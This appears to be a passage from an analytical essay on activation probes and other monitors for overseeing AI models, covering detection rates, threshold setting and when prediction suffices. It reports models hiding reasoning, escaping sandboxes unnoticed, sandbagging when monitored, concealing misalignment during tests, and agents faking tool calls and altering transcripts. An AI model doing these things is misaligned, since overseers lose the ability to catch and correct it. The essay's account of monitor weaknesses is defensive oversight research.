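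A probe reading every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 held the attackers' success rate to about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around the safeguards. The Haiku classifier kept the rate slightly lower and raised fewer false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live conversations but its verdicts normally have no effect. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, the classifier would judge about 55,000, the probe alone would judge about 945,000, and the system would refuse about 500.

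| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading every exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe-first system clearly saves compute, using about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that reads everything. The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found only one serious vulnerability, and the 95% range for that rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the rate of every older system in the table. The refusal rate was also slightly higher than for the two systems before it.

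The last column comes from people Anthropic paid to attack the system. The traffic figures measure how often the system would have refused, but not how many harmful requests from real users it would have let through.

### Google DeepMind: probes for very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's prompt, but don't examine its answer. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

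Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose a 10-token request for an attack scores 5 per token and is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.9999, almost the same as for the code alone, but the highest average in a rolling window of ten tokens is 5. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that uses a rolling window, with learned weights for the tokens inside it.

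They trained most of the probes on short prompts only and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

| Reader | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
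| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Sum of the highest token scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times the resources. The rolling window worked nearly as well without them. Using the highest token scores caught every long attack but falsely flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances for a harmless token to score highly.

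To compare monitors, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but a monitor can miss many attacks and still have a low weighted error. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% but missed 42% of the attacks in a set generated by automated red-teaming, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. Kramár and colleagues write that one of the probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results table Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) both have lower weighted errors than any probe.

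A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as those language models, so the practical choice is usually to combine the two. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining inputs to a language model. One combination with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

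All these error rates come from labeled test sets. Real traffic arrives without labels, and in a layered system people or stronger models label only the cases that earlier layers escalate to them.

### OpenAI: layers of review for agents

Anthropic and Google use their probes to detect misuse by users. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of agents for misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by the model. Activation probes are layer 0 of the system. They are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and a further stage of automated investigation, and then people respond.

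OpenAI evaluates the system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming, and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents can't reveal a type of failure that nobody has noticed, but a traffic audit can if it includes activity that no layer flagged.

### Estimating what a monitor missed

James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) analyses the bias that comes from using non-randomly selected samples. Wage records, for example, cover only people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect pay. Heckman's correction estimates each person's chance of entering the sample and adjusts for it. This helps little when a monitor uses an alarm threshold, because exchanges below the threshold have no chance of review. Any estimate for them depends on an assumed relationship between score and harm, and the reviewed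 cases can't confirm that the relationship holds below the threshold.

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 exchanges and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm that 400 of those are bad. The record shows that 4% of the flags were correct. It doesn't determine recall, the share of all bad exchanges that the monitor caught, because nobody has read the other 990,000. Recall could be anywhere from 0.04% (400/990,400), if all of those are bad, to 100%, if none are.

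The reviewers then read a random 5% of the unflagged exchanges, a sample of 49,500, and find 5 bad ones. Each one represents 20 bad exchanges in the full unflagged set, so the monitor missed about 100, and recall is about 400/500 = 80%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 5 exchanges. The 95% range for the expected count is 1.6 to 11.7, which means between 32 and 233 missed exchanges and a recall between 63% and 93%.

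Even if the sample contained no bad exchanges, the operator could say with 95% confidence only that the monitor had missed at most about 60 such exchanges, so recall was at least 87%.

These calculations assume that reviewers make no mistakes, and even a very small error rate can invalidate them. If reviewers wrongly judge one harmless exchange in 10,000 to be harmful, they will produce about five false finds in a sample of 49,500, as many as the total number of finds in the example. A second, more careful review of the five finds would correct this with little effort. Missed cases are harder to correct, because finding them means rereading the whole sample.

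Reviewers can often learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily near the threshold. They might read 25% of the exchanges just below it and 2.5% of those far below it, then count each miss they find as 4 or 40 misses, respectively. This gives a more precise estimate of the total number of misses if most are near the threshold. But each miss found far below the threshold adds 40 to the estimate, so the operator can't rule out a large number of low-scoring failures without a lot of reading.

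Samples of this size cannot reliably detect very rare harms. If the unflagged traffic contained ten catastrophic exchanges, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time. For such cases, developers have to rely on deliberate attacks by testers, who may not behave like real attackers.

Selective review can also distort the apparent relationship between a signal and harm. Suppose 1% of exchanges are harmful, whatever score a probe gives them. Reviewers read all 10,000 high-scoring exchanges and find 100 harmful ones. Among the 90,000 low-scoring exchanges, they read only those that users complained about, which happen to be the 900 harmful ones. In the review file, 1% of the high-scoring exchanges are harmful and 100% of the low-scoring ones are. An analyst using only this file would conclude that a high score protects against harm, and a probe retrained on it would learn the same false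 relationship.

User reactions can help find failures without relying on a monitor's flags. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then check whether the assistant had caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do.

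Operators can also roughly check a monitor's recall by comparing its flags with failures found separately. If user reactions lead to 50 bad conversations and the monitor had already flagged 40 of them, its recall on that group is 80%. Applying this figure to all failures assumes the monitor is equally good at catching the ones that don't upset anyone. That is doubtful for misuse, since a user who gets the dangerous help they wanted has no reason to be unhappy. Estimating recall from a random sample of conversations avoids this assumption.

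### Turning a score into an alarm

Even if reviewers have labelled every case, so that selection is no longer a problem, a monitor with a high AUROC may be useless as an alarm. If 8 of 100 harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 92 score below every bad case, a random bad case outscores a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases has to set the threshold above the scores of all the bad cases, so the monitor catches none of them.

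Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a result much like this among four tests on small open models. Gao chose the thresholds using data kept separate from the test cases, but had already seen earlier results on the benchmarks behind the first two tests:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-alarm budget | Caught at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
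| Model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| Web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

In the first two tests, the monitor combined activations with features of the text. Text features alone caught 38% of high-stakes conversations and 61% of refusals at the 5% budget, so reading activations helped. But activations are a fixed function of the text and add no information to it, so a good enough monitor that read only the text could in principle do equally well.

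The zero in the third test needs some qualification because it comes from a probe that averaged activations over the whole request, Gao's secondary choice. The main probe, on the last token, caught 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% budget and 20 at the 10% budget. The AUROC of 0.922 also describes single attempts, while each of the 38 cases combines up to ten attempts at the same task. The sample is just below the minimum of 40 cases that Gao set in advance. Still, a monitor that caught at least 10% of such cases on average would be unlikely to miss all 38.

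Grouping attempts matters because an agent gives its monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each check of a harmless task has a false-alarm rate p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 23% with five checks, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. If the checks aren't independent, the figure for ten can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator who measures false alarms per check therefore doesn't know how many harmless tasks the monitor will interrupt. The operator can fix this by taking the highest score from each harmless task and setting the threshold based on those scores.

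Gao did this for the planted-instruction test, but thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 10% of cases still produced them on 19% to 20%. The cases used to set the thresholds evidently differed from the test cases, which is a harder problem than counting in the wrong units.

The fourth test shows how much harmless data an operator needs. With m harmless tasks, the strictest threshold the data can support is the highest score among them. The probability that more than a share α of future harmless tasks would exceed that threshold is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. If the limit on the false-alarm rate, α, is 5%, m must be at least 59 to bring this probability below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. A 10% limit requires 29 tasks. Gao had 23 independent tasks, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this on a dashboard as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading.

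A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. When Gao trained the refusal probe to do well specifically at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at a 10% false-alarm budget rose from 78% to 81%. This was an exploratory result on data Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at the 5% budget reduced the share from 72% to 57%.

### Models that are harder to monitor

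Operating records also go out of date as models change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on AISI's tests of advanced models before release in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often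 models do this in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

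That 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so undetected escapes happened in about 0.36 × 45% = 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test measures what the model could do when asked, and gives little evidence of how often a released model would try.

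In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that better base models and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without writing out the steps. They also report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they suggest that written reasoning will keep becoming less useful to monitors. The researchers note that monitors can also examine a model's actions and activations.

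This strengthens the case for activation readers, because reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to take place in its activations. The monitor in the sandbox test read only actions, so its failures don't show what a probe would have missed.

Probes may become harder to build and check. Developers can get labels from written reasoning, for instance by collecting transcripts in which a model mentions that it suspects a test. If models stop mentioning their suspicions, the remaining labelled examples will come from cases where the model was most open about them, and a probe trained on those examples may not recognise cases where it was less open.

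Natural experiments with sampled tokens would also become less useful if models did more of their reasoning between one token and the next, because a passive monitor would have fewer random choices to compare.

### Underperformance without an alarm

凤凰网科技 also reports that AISI found that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. Deliberate underperformance is especially difficult for a monitor to detect because the agent touches no forbidden file and sends no suspicious message, and a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

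Suppose a coding agent solved 60% of the tasks in a log, and every task came with a note saying that high scores would lead to restrictions on the model. The log doesn't show how the agent would have done without the note. It also contains no alarms, and 60% may seem a reasonable score for difficult work.

A developer can test the note's effect by giving the agent 400 tasks in two versions that are identical except for the note. If the agent solves 80% without the note and 60% with it, the note almost certainly caused the drop, because the tasks are equally difficult and a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. Like deleting the deadline from the coding agent's instructions, this test intervenes on the input, so passive logs can't replace it.

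The result would still not show why performance fell. The agent might hold back on purpose because of the note, get distracted by it, or mistake it for part of the task. A third version could help separate these explanations by using a note of the same length and style that gives the agent no reason to score badly. If performance fell equally with that note, distraction would be the more likely cause.

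## Decisions: when prediction is enough for oversight, and when it is not

Whether an operator needs to know why a monitor raised an alarm depends on what the operator plans to do next. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar point about public policy, using two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, while someone who faces a drought and is considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

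### Umbrellas and rain dances

Let X be an action, Y an outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more of the action is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the action's direct benefit. For an umbrella, it is large in rain and slightly negative in sunshine, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The product on the right is the benefit of changing the outcome, and calculating it requires knowing the causal effect ∂Y/∂X. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so for them the product is zero. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so any benefit has to come from the product.

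Kleinberg and colleagues applied this to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gains little from the operation. On average, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. Among the 1% of patients whom a statistical model rated most at risk, the death rate was 43.5% in the paper's table and 56% in its text. A planner could offer those operations to other patients without knowing why the high-risk patients were dying.

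Prediction is enough for oversight when the response is to stop an agent's run or call a reviewer. The monitor only has to predict whether the run will turn harmful if nobody steps in, because these responses keep the harm from reaching anyone, whatever produced the warning signal. Editing an activation to change what the model will do also requires evidence that the activation affects that behavior.

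### When acting is worth its cost

For an umbrella-type action, the operator should act when

probability of harm × harm averted > cost of acting

Suppose an agent has probability p of deleting a customer's data, which would cost $5,000. A human review costs $25 and prevents the deletion 80% of the time, so it is worthwhile when p × 0.8 × 5,000 > 25, or when p is above about 0.6%. Stopping the run always prevents the deletion but wastes $250 of work, so it is better than review only when 5,000p − 250 > 4,000p − 25, or when p is above 22.5%. The operator should therefore leave a run alone below 0.6%, send it to a reviewer between 0.6% and 22.5%, and stop it above that, and can do so without knowing why p is high.

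The rule needs a probability, and a probe's output of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of a bad outcome. The operator has to check how often audited runs with that score turned out badly. If only 4% did, new runs with that score should go to a reviewer.

When reviewers are short of time, the size of the harm matters as much as its probability. An unauthorised deletion with a probability of 60% and a harm of 100 should come before an unauthorised file-read with a probability of 90% and a harm of 5, because the expected harms are 60 and 4.5. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring the size of the harm. The test used 384 pairs of requests to an assistant. Both requests in a pair were for the same operation on the same resource, but only one had permission. The system blocked the 10% of requests with the highest scores and sent the next 10% to a reviewer.

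A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and the system's average loss was 3.33. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation lowered the AUROC to 0.954, because some harmless deletions outranked forbidden reads. But the average loss also fell, to 2.16, because more of the limited budget went to dangerous requests.

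### Actions that require a cause

*Steering* changes what the model does, so the operator needs to know the edit's effect, which the log in the weapon example left undetermined.

Even knowing an edit's average effect may not be enough to choose the right edit. Suppose an overseer wants to lower a model's preference for some answer by 1. One edit lowers it by 1 on every prompt, and another lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both lower it by 1 on average, but the second misses the target by 1 on every prompt. Erramilli tested this in GPT-2 by choosing which attention heads to remove. Choosing with an estimator trained to predict the size of the miss gave an error 18.5% smaller than choosing with an estimator of average effects. When the target was a smaller change of 0.5, making no edit did better than using either estimator.

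An overseer might instead steer the model until the monitor's reading looks right. Suppose the reading and the property it tracks both start at 2, and each unit of steering lowers the reading by 1 but the property by only 0.5. After two units, the reading is 0 but the property is still 1. The monitor was accurate before the steering, so the steering caused all of the error.

*Retraining* requires knowing what in the training produced a behaviour. The activation descriptions gave a clue to why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, but the explanation was in partly translated training examples.

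*Assigning blame* for an incident is a counterfactual question, which even a perfect experiment may leave open, as in the deadline example.

*Certifying that a model has no bad goal* requires predicting what it would do in situations that may not have arisen yet. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such a goal, and that the monitor would have had a 20% chance of revealing it during testing. If the monitor flags nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability falls only to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. If the monitor would have had a 95% chance of revealing the goal, the probability falls to about 0.6%. Logs from a model whose goals are unknown can't show how often the monitor would reveal a bad goal, so someone has to test it on models known to have one, under conditions in which they would act on it.

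### Valid labels and stable inputs

One condition for relying on prediction alone is that the labels used to build the monitor mean what the operator thinks they mean. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe for malicious instructions placed on an agent's screen. The probe separated attacked screens from clean ones well, but it did equally well at separating clean screens from screens whose banners contained scrambled text. It couldn't reliably tell malicious banners from scrambled ones. The probe may still have picked up something about the content, but its high score came from a test in which every attack had a banner and no clean screen did, so an operator who used it would be stopping agents for seeing banners.

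The inputs must also stay similar enough for one threshold to work. In Erramilli's permission test, some requests involved deletions or a text format absent from the training data. The probe ranked requests perfectly within each group, but its scores were on a different scale in each. With a single threshold, 63% of all blocks and reviews went to new deletion requests in familiar formats. When both the operation and the format were new, the probe caught only 29% of forbidden requests, while a monitor reading the model's output scores caught 70%.

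Recalibrating the scores for each group might fix this, but the operator would need labelled examples from every group and would have none for unexpected kinds of traffic. Random audits, as described for deployed monitors, can reveal a shift to such traffic after it has started.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Acting on an accurate prediction can still do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether the agent would fail its task. This critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the software undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The critic read text, but a monitor that reads activations would face the same problem.

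On questions that required combining several facts, undoing the action lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. Another agent's rate fell from 57% to 53%, and a third's stayed at 70%. Adding a warning instead was no better. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, where the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it after the interruption.

More accurate predictions wouldn't have helped much. The agent that started at 57% scored 49% when it was interrupted at random moments, about as often as the critic interrupted it, and 51% with the critic in the same test. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the three agents would have gained 4 to 8 percentage points. They would have gained 7 to 11 points from choosing the better of two finished runs with perfect judgement.

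Let p be the share of tasks an agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

so the intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). This is the threshold rule again, with spoiled successes as the cost of acting. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the intervention to pay. It failed 89% of the time, which gives an expected gain of 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, or about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8.

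The formula is an accounting identity, so it must hold for the tasks used to measure r and d. But an operator needs a small pilot to predict later results, and Vasudev and colleagues checked this on one benchmark. The agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run of the pilot, so the estimate of d was rough. Still, a pilot like this would easily have revealed a loss of 26 points. The pilot is also an experiment, because it compares the same tasks with and without the intervention.

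Checking the monitor's accuracy after deployment is no substitute for this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that tries to reduce overtreatment by giving radiotherapy only to cancer patients with good survival prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though they are the ones who benefit from it.

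Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it. If a new policy stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. The prediction model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the policy has widened the gap in survival between the groups. A monitor's measured performance could keep improving in the same way if it gave less computing time to coding runs it predicted would fail.

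A useful monitor can look inaccurate if reviewers step in whenever it raises an alarm, because the flagged runs then end well and look like false alarms. To check whether the forecast was right, an operator should record what the agent was about to do rather than how the run ended.

### Signals that repeat the text

Access to activations is worth paying for only if it improves decisions over what the operator can already see. Gao's argument that activations add no information to the complete text doesn't settle this, because a practical text monitor may miss things that a probe picks up cheaply. Erramilli's permission test is a case where the probe turned out to be unnecessary:

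| What the system used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every request allowed) | 5.01 |
| The requested operation only | 3.18 |
| Activations and severity | 2.16 |
| Prompt text and severity | 2.03 |
| The model's own output scores and severity | 1.74 |
| Perfect knowledge of violations and severity | 1.74 |

The output scores, which compared the model's preference for answering "block" with its preference for "allow", did almost as well as perfect knowledge. The design made this likely, because Erramilli had first confirmed that the model answered every permission question correctly. The result applies where a model openly gives the right answer, but provides little evidence about a model that conceals what it has worked out. Erramilli also added the text and output comparisons after seeing the first results.

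A second test gave activations a clear advantage. Three models read programming solutions, some with a deliberately planted flaw, or backdoor. In simulations where 1% of the solutions had a backdoor and reviewers could check 2% of them, the average numbers of backdoors missed were:

| What the monitor read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with no request to judge the code | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
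| Activations, next to a request for a verdict | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The model's output scores | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Words and characters in the text | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| A simple request to rate suspicion | 11.9 | 14.9 | 12.2 |

An activation probe performed best for every model, but the best place to read the activations varied, even between two versions of Qwen. The text classifier was also a weak baseline, since it only counted words and characters. A strong model reading the code might match the probe. An operator therefore has to repeat the comparison for each new model, giving the text monitor the same labels and review budget as the probe.

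### When policy acts on the signal

Economists learned in the 1970s that a statistical relationship can forecast well for years and then fail once a government bases policy on it. Their models showed that output was higher when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could keep output higher by permanently raising inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their decisions when policy changes.

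In one of Lucas's examples, businesses produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, since each mistakes a general price rise for higher demand for its own product. Suppose that output above its normal level, in percent, is

0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While everyone expects 2% inflation, output is 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist would find a steady relation with a slope of 0.5. If the government then keeps inflation at 4%, businesses come to expect it and the extra output disappears, though an economist using the old relation would have predicted that it would last.

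Lucas didn't dispute that econometric models forecast well over short periods, but he concluded that their forecasting record provided no evidence about the effects of a new policy.

Training a model against its own monitor creates the same problem. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs have a high probe score, and the agent misreports its results in 40% of those runs and 4% of the rest, or 11.2% overall. The developer adds a training penalty for high scores until only 1% of runs have one. If the misreporting rates in the two groups stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to about 4.4%. But training could also satisfy the penalty by moving the information to a direction the probe doesn't read. Misreporting would then stay at 11.2%, and nearly all of it would occur in runs with low scores. Researchers who train against a probe therefore also test refitted probes.

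The businesses in Lucas's example adapt because they form expectations, but a model in training can adapt to a monitor without knowing it exists, because the training procedure keeps whatever changes reduce the penalty. A developer can also apply this pressure by accident. If it discards flagged conversations and trains the next model on the rest, it is selecting for bad behaviour that the monitor misses. Stopping runs without feeding the results into training does not change the model, so the relation between score and behaviour is more likely to hold.

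People and agents can also adapt to monitoring. Erramilli cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents faked some tool calls and tried to alter the transcripts they expected an evaluator to read, but showed little interest in changing reasoning they didn't expect anyone to log. This suggests that a signal's value depends partly on who knows about it. The backdoors in Erramilli's tests were fixed in advance, so the low miss rates don't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to evade them.

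### Measured usefulness against causal claims

Researchers disagree about how much oversight requires a causal account of what a monitor reads. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for doing without one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team has given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now judges its tools by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen so that success would be evidence of progress on a safety goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a probe, and designing new ones only if those fail.

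The team's best argument is its experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few latents. The accuracy scores rose, but nobody could say what a given score meant for any practical purpose. The team learned much more from proxy tasks. For example, its theory of what the latents represented led it to expect that probes built on them would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but a direct test showed that they mostly didn't.

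*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example of success from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. According to Nanda, simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. The researchers did not need a complete account of how the model recognises tests, but they did need to intervene, because a monitor that only read the direction could not have produced the 8% figure.

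Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. A developer who has only measured success learns of such a failure when it happens. Stating the assumption behind the success, for instance that sentiment and topic varied separately in the training data, lets the developer check it beforehand and know what to expect if it is false. They accept that knowing only that a method works may be enough for exploration, but not for deployment where safety depends on the method.

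Under their own framework, a detector has to meet weaker requirements than an edit. Take the probe from the numerical example, with the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and describe the same activations by their sum u = h₁ + h₂ and difference v = h₁ − h₂. The score becomes 0.5u + 1.5v − 0.5, so the probe works equally well in either description. The result of an edit, however, depends on the description. Setting h₁ to zero turns the activation (1.5, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), while setting u to zero turns it into (0.5, −0.5). A developer who wants to "switch off the first variable" has to know which description matches the variables the model uses, and can't learn this from the probe's accuracy.

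The pragmatic approach is therefore convincing for alarms on ordinary traffic, where the operator can keep measuring the error rate on fresh random samples. It is weaker where no such samples exist, as with rare catastrophes, attackers who adapt, or models that will change in the next round of training. Joshi and colleagues are right that only an argument about why the monitor works can cover those cases, but that argument rests on assumptions that the logs often can't confirm.

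### What each oversight task needs

In the table below, "passive monitor" means a monitor that reads activations from all layers and has access to the text and to labels from human audits, but makes no edits.

| Task | Evidence it needs | Can a passive monitor supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a run to a reviewer | Probability of harm, its likely size, and the cost and success rate of review | Yes for the probability, if random audits keep it calibrated |
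| Stop a run | Probability of harm and the cost of lost work | Yes for the probability, and the cost is usually easy to measure |
| Interrupt or correct an agent midway | How often this rescues failing runs and spoils good ones | No, this takes a trial with the intervention on and off |
| Judge a filter or a model update | Behaviour in comparable groups with and without the change | Sometimes, if a threshold or a staggered release creates such groups |
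| Steer against a behaviour | The edit's effect at that strength on similar prompts | No, though offline tests on the same model can |
| Retrain to remove a behaviour | The training data or rewards behind it, and a check that training did not target | No, but its readings can suggest where to look |
| Explain one incident | What would have happened on that occasion without the suspected cause | No, but its logs can make an exact replay possible |
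| Certify that a bad goal is absent | Behaviour in situations that would bring the goal out, and the monitor's detection rate on models that have one | No, and silence is weak evidence if that rate is unknown |
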